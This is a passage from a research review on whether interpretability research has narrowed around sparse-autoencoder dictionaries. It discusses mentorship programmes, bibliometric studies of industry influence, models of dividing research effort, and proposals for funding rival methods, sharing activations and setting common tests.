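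The Anthropic Fellows Program is a more direct route into a lab. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, an article on a site that lists grants, reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40% joined Anthropic full-time. Mechanistic interpretability is one of several research areas fellows can work in. If the hiring figure is right, the programme may draw people away from universities and open models, even when their fellowship projects use neither dictionaries nor closed models.

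The closest available figure to a head count by method comes from Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on dictionaries and related methods. That would be 10–20% of the 500 technical researchers in MATS's 2024 estimate, though the field has grown since. The 50–100 figure is rough because the people it covers include Lindsey, whose team uses several other tools. Parameter decomposition has no head count of its own because Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* puts APD and SPD in a separate category with work on induction (how models continue a repeated pattern) and on rewriting MLPs as polynomials.

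Topic labels are a poor substitute for a count like this. SPAR, another mentorship programme, listed 137 projects for spring 2026 and tagged them by topic. One project tagged "mechanistic interpretability" looks for directions linked to deception and power-seeking to halt harmful behaviour. It works with activations, but nothing in its description requires a feature dictionary.

### Is the community too closed?

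Stephen Casper made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from early 2023. Casper argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety had become isolated from the wider field and had renamed or reinvented existing ideas. Work on superposition, for example, was closely related to older academic research on disentangled representations. Casper also wanted researchers to judge tools by whether they helped with practical tasks. In May 2024, Casper faulted Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet by that standard, as it had not beaten existing tools at anything useful.

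Some features of MATS support the criticism. When it chooses mentors, it considers what "trusted experts" think of them, and it planned to improve the process by setting up an advisory board of senior figures in AI safety. People who already agree about what matters could easily end up choosing one another. Funders also overlapped with the researchers behind feature dictionaries. Drew and colleagues thank Tristan Hume, among others, for making the winter programme possible. Hume helped write *Toy Models of Superposition* and directed money through the funding platform Manifund, though this doesn't show that he influenced the choice of topics.

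However, MATS was open to its critics. Casper mentored in that cohort, and 16 of the 23 mentors were new to the programme. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had also funded university researchers whose careers were well outside AI safety.

Defenders can also point to the trainees' later work. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* names Josh Engels and Arthur Conmy as former scholars of Nanda's. Engels helped lead the 2025 study that found little advantage in SAE probes, and later signed the DeepMind post that questioned the field's investment in SAEs. Conmy co-authored Gemma Scope 2. Nanda's stream therefore trained both a prominent critic of SAEs and a maker of the largest public suite of them. Three of VPD's eight authors were at MATS. The Anthropic Fellows Program produced the neuron studies by Shone and Dunlap and the J++ lens, an improved Jacobian lens.

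These examples are good evidence against the claim that the programmes enforce one method, but weaker evidence against Casper's complaint, which was about where ideas come from. Engels's doubts about SAEs came from within the group that had promoted them. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde developed with Lindsey, extends an Anthropic tool. But they also borrowed a way of computing the lens from another recent project that relies on layerwise relevance propagation, which academics in Germany had published by 2015, so outside ideas do get in, if slowly. Some of the most damaging evidence about dictionaries also came from outside both programmes, when Paulo and Belrose tested dictionaries across random seeds at EleutherAI.

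### Why the projects look alike

Trainees' projects could be similar because funders chose the method, trainees followed their mentors, or free tools made one method the easiest to use. The dates help a little in distinguishing these explanations.

The case that funders influence what scholars work on is the weakest. Of the 42 scholars from the winter cohort who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their projects, 30 received money. But the scholars had already chosen those projects with their mentors. Funders can still influence the choice indirectly, since Drew and colleagues say the number of scholars MATS can support depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors.

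Mentors have a more direct influence. Most commonly they "shaped" their scholars' projects, and some assigned the topic. Beginners are likely to be the easiest to influence, and five of the eight scholars in one of Nanda's 2025 cohorts had little experience of mechanistic interpretability at the start. But many applicants wanted to work on interpretability before they had a mentor. It was the most popular interest among the 1,331 people whose applications MATS analysed in 2024. Their interest may have come from the mentors on offer, papers from the labs or the subject itself.

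Large free suites of dictionaries cannot explain why the early 2024 cohort concentrated on interpretability, because that cohort presented its work in March and Gemma Scope was not released until the end of July. Smaller dictionaries and Neuronpedia were already available and may have contributed. The large suites could have had more effect on which methods later trainees used, but the share of projects on interpretability does not measure that.

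Better data could separate the three causes:

- **Funders.** Open Philanthropy asked for 300-word outlines and told some applicants to revise and resubmit. Comparing the two versions would show whether its feedback changed their methods. AISI could check whether proposals with similar review scores had different chances of funding depending on the method, using the 41 shortlisted projects that it turned down.
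- **Mentors.** MATS now matches people by combining mentors' rankings with applicants' own. Some applicants must narrowly miss a mentor who uses dictionaries and join another stream instead. If they and the people who narrowly got in use different methods two years later, the mentor is the likely reason.
- **Free tools.** Suppose 20 out of every 100 interpretability papers on each of two similar models use dictionaries. One model then gets a free suite, and a year later the counts are 45 and 30. The general trend accounts for 10 of the extra papers on the first model, and the suite for about 15. This works only if the suite's makers did not pick a model that dictionary researchers were about to adopt anyway.

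Nanda's change of mind makes it possible to test, without private records, whether mentors or free tools matter more. Dictionaries became easier to get after March 2025, while Nanda became less keen on them. If Nanda's later scholars used dictionaries less than earlier ones did, and use did not fall among scholars with other mentors, mentors matter more. MATS has already collected applications, mentor evaluations and alumni publications across five cohorts to improve its selection, so someone would only have to label the publications by method.

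## Publication studies of industry influence on research topics

Studies of AI as a whole have found that papers involving companies cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but they have not found that companies narrow the rest of the field. Better causal evidence comes from biomedicine, where economists compared subfields that lost a leading scientist with similar ones that did not. Both kinds of evidence apply only loosely to interpretability, and the available counts of interpretability papers are not broken down by method.

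### Measuring diversity

The main study of AI topics, by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, uses three measures that can disagree. Balance depends only on how evenly papers divide among topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means more concentration. Rao-Stirling diversity also takes account of how different the topics are. For each pair of topics it multiplies the two shares by the distance between them, and then adds the results:

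Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ

Weitzman diversity does not depend on each topic's share. It is calculated by joining the most similar topics first, then joining the resulting groups, and adding up the distances at which they join.

Suppose interpretability had only three topics: SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition. SAEs and transcoders are closely related, so let the distance between them be 0.2, and let parameter decomposition be 0.8 from each.

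| | SAEs | Transcoders | Parameter decomposition | Sum of squares | Rao-Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Field B | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| Field C | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Fields A and B are equally concentrated, but B has a higher Rao-Stirling score because its second-largest topic is less like its largest. Almost all of Field C's papers are about SAEs, yet it has the same Weitzman score as the others because a topic with only a few papers still counts toward the score.

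In measuring the distance between topics, Klinger and colleagues treat two topics as close if they often occur in the same papers. In interpretability, this could understate diversity. If more papers compared parameter decomposition with transcoders, as the VPD paper did, the measure would treat the two methods as closer and measured diversity would fall, even though researchers were taking parameter decomposition more seriously as an alternative.

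### The range of topics in company research

Klinger and colleagues picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020, using category and vocabulary. An algorithm sorted the words in their abstracts into 750 topics, and the team dropped 193 that were too generic or hard to interpret. They used a public database of institutions to work out which papers involved companies.

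Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread, then levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity followed a different course, growing earlier. The overall pattern is closer to a plateau than to the "narrowing" in the paper's title, and it mostly held under a different definition of AI and a different topic algorithm.

The team then repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with at least one company-affiliated author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. They focused more on advertising, recommendation systems and graphics processors, and less on health, law and ethics, and AI techniques other than deep learning.

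The result is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published. Being a company was associated with a statistically clear reduction in diversity in only two of the nine basic comparisons. They repeated each comparison with a separate adjustment for every organisation, but this cannot isolate the effect of being a company, because organisations don't change from companies to universities or the reverse. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford), although the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain.

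The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019 and about a fifth in early 2020. Their share was not growing when diversity levelled off, so the timing does not suggest that companies narrowed the field simply by publishing more of its papers. They could still have influenced what others worked on. Papers involving companies had 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the rest, and were still cited about twice as often after adjusting for year, topic and number of institutions. About 60% of the company papers also had a co-author from a university or other educational institution.

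Klinger and colleagues suspect that citations and joint projects spread the companies' priorities, but they call their analysis descriptive rather than causal. Companies may have moved into topics that were already growing, or the success of deep learning may have attracted both companies and universities. If anything, individual organisations covered slightly more topics over time. The field's overall diversity could still have stagnated if they all added the same topics, regardless of which organisations added them first.

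Using shares at all is also a problem in a growing field, because a method's share can fall while work on it increases. If a rival method goes from 20 papers out of 100 to 100 out of 1,000, its share halves, but five times as much work is going into it. For the claim that rivals get too little attention to develop, the number of papers may matter more than the share.

### Industry's share of people, computing and papers

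MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They measured how much of AI research involves industry, using data on hiring, models, conference papers and benchmarks.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
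| Papers at leading AI conferences, with at least one industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Ahmed and colleagues' 38% is much higher than the roughly 10% that Klinger and colleagues give for companies' share of participation in AI research. Ahmed and colleagues looked only at leading conferences and counted a paper in full if it had at least one industry co-author. Klinger and colleagues' method counts a paper by one company and three universities as a quarter industry.

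Neither figure shows how industry affects the range of topics. Ahmed and colleagues cite Klinger and colleagues on that point, as does *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how norms in AI research have changed. The three papers therefore should not count as separate confirmations that AI research has narrowed.

A more recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025), examines funding instead of authorship in about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers had more influence on later work, increasingly cited one another, and tended to cite recent research. Researchers who cite this narrowly could miss good ideas from elsewhere. But the same pattern could appear if companies paid for work on new topics, where there are few older or independently funded papers to cite. The data also end before *Towards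 Monosemanticity* made feature dictionaries popular.

Industry ties vary more clearly by topic in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that 49% of the published research it covers has ties to industry. These ties are unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and sparse in work on the dynamics of the platforms. This is still a correlation, but social media companies have an obvious interest in which of those subjects gets studied. It is hard to see a similar commercial reason for AI labs to prefer studying feature dictionaries to studying neurons. If the labs have narrowed the range of interpretability methods, they have probably done so by setting an example and making one method convenient.

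### What happens when a star scientist dies

Showing that a dominant researcher holds others back requires knowing what the field would have done without that person. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, estimated this from the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

They began with papers that each star had published as last author in the star's last five years. In the life sciences, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm used words and keywords to find others on similar subjects, ignoring citations and co-authorship. They treated each set of related papers as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields.

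The team then found comparison papers from the same journal and year by stars who were still alive. The stars had to be of similar age, and the papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. For example, a 1998 *Science* paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, one of the stars who died, had as a match a paper on hepatitis C that Alan Perelson published in *Science* that year. There were 31,142 comparison subfields in total.

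The effect is estimated by comparing the changes in the two groups. Suppose outsiders published ten papers a year in each of two matched subfields. After the star in one subfield dies, they publish nine a year there and eight in the other. Output has fallen in both, but the estimated effect of the death is a 12.5% increase, because nine is one-eighth more than eight.

After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes imply an overall rise of about 5%. The team's direct estimate was similar, at 5.2%, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

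Outsiders published 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, while their output in the bottom quarter did not clearly change. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream problems but drew more on ideas from outside it.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Consistent with this, outsiders' output rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations but only 4% after the death of a less-cited one. The stars had not kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a grant panel of the US National Institutes of Health and only three had been journal editors. Newcomers also seemed scarcer where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, or where the subfield shared a tight set of ideas.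 These comparisons between types of subfield are only correlations.

The main result is much stronger evidence of a causal effect than anything in the industry studies. The two groups of subfields were on similar paths before the deaths, and the main results also hold for sudden deaths alone. But the result measures the effect of losing a person, which may differ from the effect of losing a laboratory or a free tool. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying it to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the work. Research on closed frontier models resembles particle physics in some of these ways.

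### Counts of interpretability papers

Counts of interpretability papers all show fast growth but differ in most other respects. A keyword search in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications on "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. Keyword searches miss papers that use other terms, and much of the field's work appears as preprints and blog posts.

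Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) report in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* that submissions to the workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. AI tools probably account for some of this increase. Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of submissions and were more likely than average to read as AI-generated. The organisers rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because of incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references.

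None of these counts separates work on dictionaries from work on neurons or weights, whereas the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers only SAEs. Its 138 studies include 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to 12 October. The 2026 count is 3.7 times the 2024 count, but workshop submissions rose 5.6-fold in the same period, so SAEs' share of the field could have fallen while the number of SAE papers grew. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their totals as a growth curve, partly because they date a preprint by its later published version.

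Still, the survey suggests that the field may increasingly be using dictionaries instead of improving them. The share of studies mainly about dictionary design fell from 5 of 18 in 2024 to 10 of 66 in 2026. SAE studies also did not decline after Google DeepMind lowered its priority for SAE research in March 2025, perhaps because the people who use dictionaries take longer to change course than the people who make them.

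Counting interpretability studies by method looks feasible. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies, organised by a taxonomy made for the field because general academic categories are too coarse. For example, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) measures concentration from a single primary topic per paper, which probably wouldn't distinguish an SAE paper from one on neurons. With labels for the kind of decomposition each study uses, researchers could calculate Rao-Stirling diversity for each year and compare papers with and without lab co-authors.

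### How far the findings apply to interpretability

Even with such labels, yearly figures would be noisy. If dictionaries had a steady 40% share of a field with 100 papers a year, chance alone would often change the number of dictionary papers by seven from one year to the next. One productive team could change it by a similar amount. Klinger and colleagues could detect a plateau in AI because they had tens of thousands of papers.

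Interpretability's main tools are free, unlike those of AI at large. Universities may be unable to train the largest models, but they can download a dictionary, so a shortage of resources is a weaker explanation for narrowness in interpretability. Free tools can still influence which methods researchers use. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers were especially likely to mention code and code-sharing sites, and they suggest that releasing code encourages others to adopt the companies' techniques. The worry about reference dictionaries depends on the same mechanism, which can operate without excluding anyone.

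The study of star scientists also suggests that people may avoid a subject even when nobody controls the grants. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for alternatives to SAEs therefore doesn't show that researchers felt free to compete with the labs. However, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both turned to other priorities by the end of 2026. That makes a lasting commitment to one method less likely than in AI as a whole, where deep learning has dominated for more than a decade.

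DeepMind's move away from SAE research in 2025 somewhat resembles a field's loss of a star scientist, and new work on neurons did follow. But the return to neurons might well have happened at the same time without that move. The disappointing results behind it were public, so they alone could have put other researchers off SAEs, and Cammarata, who did much to revive interest in neurons, was hardly an outsider.

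## Models of divided research effort and the portfolios they support

A narrow field is a problem only if a wider spread of effort would find more. Philosophers of science have studied this question with simple mathematical models of how a community divides its people among competing methods. In these models, the community often does better by backing a less promising method alongside the leading one, but high starting costs, shared flaws or a tight deadline can reverse this result. The best research portfolio for interpretability (its division of money, compute and people among methods) depends on which of these conditions hold.

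### When a less likely method deserves support

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing at structures and building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are the better bet, so every chemist uses them. If X-rays don't work for this molecule, the community never finds the answer, although each chemist made a sensible choice.

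Suppose n of the N chemists use X-rays, and their chance of success is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p₁ is the chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. The first few chemists add a lot to the chance and later ones add less and less. Model-building has a lower ceiling, p₂, and gets the other N − n chemists. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. At the best division, moving a chemist either way makes no difference:

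p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n))

Solving for n gives

n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k)

Some chemists should build models whenever this n is below N, that is, when ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN. This is more likely to hold when the community is large, returns come quickly and the two methods are close in promise.

Other methods need a critical mass, with returns that start slowly, speed up and then level off. Kitcher finds that the community should staff both methods if each can reach its full potential with less than half the community. If either method would need everyone to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the better one. In intermediate cases, it can be best to give both methods fewer people than they need to reach their full potential.

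The two cases probably apply to different alternatives to dictionaries. One researcher with an open-weight model can learn something about neurons in a week. Parameter decomposition seems closer to the critical-mass case, because a team learns little about a model until the search for damaging removals and the importance predictions work together.

Researchers who care about credit may divide themselves sensibly between two methods without any planning. If everyone who uses a successful method has an equal chance of a prize, each person's chance falls as the method becomes crowded, so some people switch to the other. This fails when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because the first person to switch gains nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

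### How early agreement can end a search

Kitcher's chemists know each method's prospects from the start, but researchers usually have to learn them by trying the methods, so a community can give up on a good method after a few unlucky results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think the new treatment is better, so only they test it.

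The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment was better and 0.6 if it was worse, so each multiplies the odds that it is better by two-thirds. After everyone has seen both results, the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody prefers the new treatment any more, so nobody tests it again, and work on the old one provides no evidence that could correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one result, the estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56 and the tests would have continued.

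In simulations of larger groups, Zollman found that communities whose members shared results with fewer colleagues were slower to agree but more often right. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point to stomach ulcers as a real case of early agreement. An influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they blamed ulcers on acid until work in the 1980s showed that bacteria were responsible.

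*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that limited sharing helps only when learning is hard. Zollman had compared methods with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. When the better method succeeded 51% of the time, limited sharing improved a ten-person community's chance of finding it by less than two percentage points. At 52.5%, the benefit vanished. It also shrank when the community was larger or ran more trials between updates.

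Communities that share less can take far longer to find the better method. With 100 researchers and two methods with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, communities that shared everything found the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Communities in which each person heard from only two neighbours always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend continuing to share data and preventing early agreement in other ways, such as having some researchers persist with both methods or requiring more evidence before anyone drops one. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) likewise treats reduced communication as only one of five ways to avoid settling too soon.

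Learning is hard in interpretability partly because few people work on each method and the scores they use to compare methods are unreliable. But Zollman's medical example assumes that work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, which fits interpretability poorly. The researchers who tested SAE probes also had to run linear probes, and the team behind VPD trained transcoders for comparison. Researchers also returned to neurons, although it took years. Early agreement on dictionaries probably did more to delay work on rival methods than to end it.

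### A worked portfolio

Suppose a funder has 10 units of work to divide between methods A and B. After n units, A succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − e^(−n/3)) and B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/3)). The two succeed or fail independently, and the funder needs only one to work. The numbers are invented, since nobody knows how likely any decomposition is to work.

If A gets all 10 units, the chance of success is 0.48. If A gets seven and B gets three, A's chance falls only to 0.452 and B has a chance of 0.190. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

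1 − (1 − 0.452)(1 − 0.190) = 0.56

The exact division matters little, because any split between even and 7/3 gives a chance of at least 0.55. Giving B even a single unit raises the chance from 0.48 to 0.52, about half the possible gain.

Researchers seeking credit could produce the same division without a funder. Suppose ten researchers each contribute one unit, and those who use a successful method share its credit equally. With seven on A and three on B, each A researcher expects a credit of 0.065 and each B researcher 0.063. An A researcher who moved to B would expect 0.055, and a B researcher who moved to A would expect 0.058, so no one gains by switching.

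Setup work can reverse the result. Suppose each method needs 4 units of work on code, tuning and training people before it makes any progress. If A gets all 10 units, 6 remain after setup, and the chance of success is 0.43. If the funder starts both methods, only 2 units remain. The best option is then to give both to A, making the total split 6/4, but the chance of success is only 0.24. In this example, splitting stops being worthwhile once each method needs about 2 units of setup, a fifth of the budget.

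If the same 4 units serve both methods, 6 useful units remain. Giving 4 to A and 2 to B yields 0.46, so diversity is again slightly better than concentration.

| Starting cost | Division of the 10 units | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to A | 0.48 |
| None | 7 to A, 3 to B | 0.56 |
| 4 for each method | 10 to A | 0.43 |
| 4 for each method | 6 to A, 4 to B | 0.24 |
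| 4 in total, shared | 4 shared, then 4 to A and 2 to B | 0.46 |
| None for A, 4 for B | 10 to A | 0.48 |
| None for A, 4 for B | 4 to A, 6 to B | 0.46 |

The last two rows resemble the position of a research group that can download free dictionaries. A donor has paid to start A, so the group does better than if it had to pay for A itself, but it still has no reason to start B. If the donor had also paid to start B, the group could have split its effort and had a chance of 0.56.

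The example also assumes that the methods fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that both rely on one assumption about networks that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, A is certain to work with enough effort and B has a 60% chance; if it is false, both fail. Each method's overall chance is the same as before, but if no effort is needed to get started, the 7/3 split now gives a 0.47 chance of success, slightly worse than the 0.48 from A alone. The 7/3 split loses its advantage once A would succeed in more than 84% of the cases in which B does. When the methods share a startup effort of 4, the 4/2 split loses its advantage at 56%.

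Kitcher himself assumes the other extreme, that two methods never both succeed. This would raise the figure for the 7/3 split to 0.64, making diversity look better than it usually is.

A transcoder is poor insurance against the failure of SAEs, because both describe activations as sums of a few directions from a fixed list. Studying neurons or decomposing parameters is better insurance, though neither is completely independent of dictionaries, since both also depend on a small share of the network's parts being enough to explain each input.

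### Sharing the starting costs

To share costs, Goodfire, Google DeepMind or a host such as Hugging Face could harvest a large open-weight model's activations once and let everyone use them. Google DeepMind already supplied many of its own training runs from a single store of activations when it made Gemma Scope.

Storing the 33 terabytes of activations that Goodfire harvested from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about $660 a month at the price assumed earlier, on top of roughly $1,400 for the harvest. Downloading them over a one-gigabit connection would take about three days. Users would also need Goodfire's record of which text each activation came from. Storing activations from every layer would cost far more, nearly $150,000 a month for Gemma 3 27B.

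The main objection is that stored activations mostly help dictionaries, and so could increase concentration. SAEs need nothing else. Transcoders need both the input and the output of an MLP layer, so even they could not use Goodfire's store, which holds only the residual stream after the layer. Other methods would gain less:

- ASPD trains on one weight matrix at a time, so it could use a store that held that matrix's inputs.
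- APD, SPD and VPD could not train from stored activations alone, because they have to run the model with different parts of its weights removed.
- Researchers who study neurons could look up which texts activate a neuron, if the store covered its layer, but would need the model to see what happens when they change it.
- The Jacobian lens needs gradients from the later layers.
- Natural language autoencoders could take their targets from a store, but would still have to run two copies of a language model.
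- Weight-sparse transformers are new models, so activations from an existing one are no use for training them.

A shared service that runs the model itself would help more of these methods. The closest precedent is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers read and change activations remotely. To support parameter decomposition, the service would also have to let users change weights and compute gradients through the whole model, which takes much more computation than reading activations.

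Producers could also release several decompositions of the same model. For example, Google DeepMind, the Qwen team or a group of universities could publish SAEs, neuron descriptions and a parameter decomposition for Qwen3-8B. Gemma Scope 2 partly does this by offering SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders for the same models, but all three are feature dictionaries.

The computation would be affordable. By the formula used earlier, SAEs with about 65,000 latents for all 36 layers would cost about $1,100, and ASPD for every matrix about $4,500. VPD would cost about $23,000 if its cost grew in proportion to model size. Two engineers for six months would cost much more, at $300,000.

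A joint release would do more good if it included direct comparisons. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated chemists considering two theories of burning. The older theory held that a burning solid releases a substance called phlogiston and so should get lighter, while the newer one held that it takes up oxygen and so should get heavier. Half the chemists measured only the gas absorbed, which both theories predicted equally well, and the other half measured only the change in mass.

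All the chemists started out undecided. When the groups shared only what they expected under each theory, the chemists who measured gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. Similarly, many findings about latents give someone who studies neurons little reason to change method, and vice versa. Testing both methods on the same question could persuade either researcher.

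The objection to a joint release is that it could discredit a rival method by including a poor version of it. VPD is hard to tune, and nobody has applied it to a model near this size. If dictionary specialists trained it badly, users would reasonably conclude that the method doesn't work. Each method's developers should therefore train it themselves, which limits the release to methods whose developers have the time.

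### Reserving money and people

A funder such as Coefficient Giving or the UK's AISI could reserve part of its interpretability budget for alternatives to the leading method. The closest precedent is Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for work that went beyond SAEs. Wu and O'Connor recommend a similar approach for science in general, giving most of the money to the most promising theories and smaller amounts to the others. Where changing topic requires new equipment or long retraining, they suggest long-term grants to protect the few laboratories still working on an unpopular theory.

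Reserving money for rival methods means giving up whatever the leading method would have achieved with it. In the worked example without starting costs, a tenth of the budget produced about half the possible gain. But at the salary assumed earlier, a tenth of a $5 million budget would pay for fewer than two engineers for a year, which is probably too few to develop a method like VPD. A funder should therefore concentrate a small reserve on one or two rivals for several years. Research on neurons needs less protection because it can be done in small projects.

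A funder with a reserve also has to decide what counts as a rival, and applicants would have an incentive to describe small changes to SAEs as new methods. The distinction can be hard to make. ASPD, for example, splits weights but includes ordinary transcoders as a special case. The funder could instead ask which known failure of dictionaries a proposal would avoid, and why. Where experts disagree about the answers, Wu and O'Connor suggest rejecting clearly weak proposals and choosing among the rest by a lottery that gives the preferred ones better odds.

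Funders can limit what they spend on methods that fail by starting with small trials. A funder would publish in advance what a method must achieve to qualify for a larger grant. The first stage might require a method to recover the known mechanisms of several small networks, and the second to match transcoders on a complete small model. Drug trials work this way, and parameter decomposition informally followed a similar path, from toy networks to a small language model.

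Suppose a first trial costs $50,000, a second costs $250,000 and a full-scale project costs $1 million. If a third of the methods pass each stage, a funder could try nine methods for $450,000, then three for $750,000 and one for $1 million. The total of $2.2 million is about a quarter of the cost of nine full-scale projects.

However, small trials can produce both false passes and false failures. One of APD's early test networks turned out to be weak evidence about the problem it was meant to represent, so a method could pass for the wrong reason. A method could also fail on a small network but work on a large one, because superposition may behave differently in layers with many neurons. Testing on several kinds of network would help. A funder could also allow a second attempt when developers can explain why the first failed, as SPD's developers did for APD.

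Money has little effect without people who know the methods. Mentorship programmes such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program could reserve places for less common methods. MATS has set targets by subject before, when it planned to reduce interpretability's share of its research. Reserving six of its 120 places in summer 2026 would have required $72,000 of compute, but those fellows would have received that anyway, so the main extra requirement would be mentors' time.

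Mentors can act as Kitcher's laboratory directors. Nanda took ten scholars in a single MATS cohort, so a mentor who switches to a rival method can bring it ten researchers at once. But few people have enough experience to supervise parameter decomposition, and each trainee leaves them less time for their own work on it. Trainees also take a risk, because spending a few months on a method that fails could leave them with little to show employers. Wu and O'Connor argue that it may be fair to compensate researchers who take such risks for everyone's benefit. A programme could do that by guaranteeing these trainees several months of further funding.

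### Common tests and access to closed models

A community that supports several methods needs a way to compare them. AISI, a university group or Neuronpedia could run the same tests on each method and on simple baselines such as prompting and linear probes. SAEBench is a precedent within dictionary research, but most of its tests require a method that produces latents. Schmidt Sciences plans a competition in which teams try to catch deceptive models, which would be open to almost any technique. At the salary assumed earlier, employing an engineer for a year to build and run a test would cost about $300,000, and the test could require little computation if entrants supplied their own decompositions.

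Wu and O'Connor describe how four teams worked in isolation, using different methods, to produce the Event Horizon Telescope's image of a black hole. The teams trained their software on test data, made their own images from the real observations and only then compared them. Because the teams had not influenced one another, the similarity of their images was better evidence that the images were right. Interpretability teams could likewise work separately, one using dictionaries, another neurons and another weight components, to look for a behaviour that organisers had secretly trained into a model.

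Common tests can also narrow a field if everyone copies the winner. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who collect data, build theories and copy parts of one another's theories. A stronger preference for theories that seemed successful improved a community's worst theories but made its best ones worse. It also made theories' predictions more similar, so the scientists explored fewer possibilities. The gap between theories' apparent and actual quality widened as problems became more complex.

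Interpretability is vulnerable to this problem because its standard scores can be misleading, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with SAEs whose training they had restricted. The simulations are far simpler than a real field, where researchers can argue about a test and improve it. But the simulations do support using test results mainly to drop methods that repeatedly lose to simple baselines, and keeping more than one of the methods that pass. Test organisers should also change the tasks regularly so that developers cannot tune their methods to those tasks.

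Methods that succeed on open models may fail on frontier models, and only the companies that own frontier models can let outsiders test this. There are partial precedents at OpenAI, which says it has let outside teams use their own methods to assess early versions of its models since GPT-4. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to the model's raw written reasoning and to a version it calls "railfree". METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report.

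The access that METR lists does not include weights or activations, so it would not have been enough to train a dictionary or study neurons. A company could let researchers run approved code on the company's machines and take away only the results. Judging by Goodfire's work on Kimi, harvesting activations would cost a few thousand dollars at most, so most of the expense would be security and staff time. OpenAI could start with the outside organisations it has already agreed to let assess its work from within.

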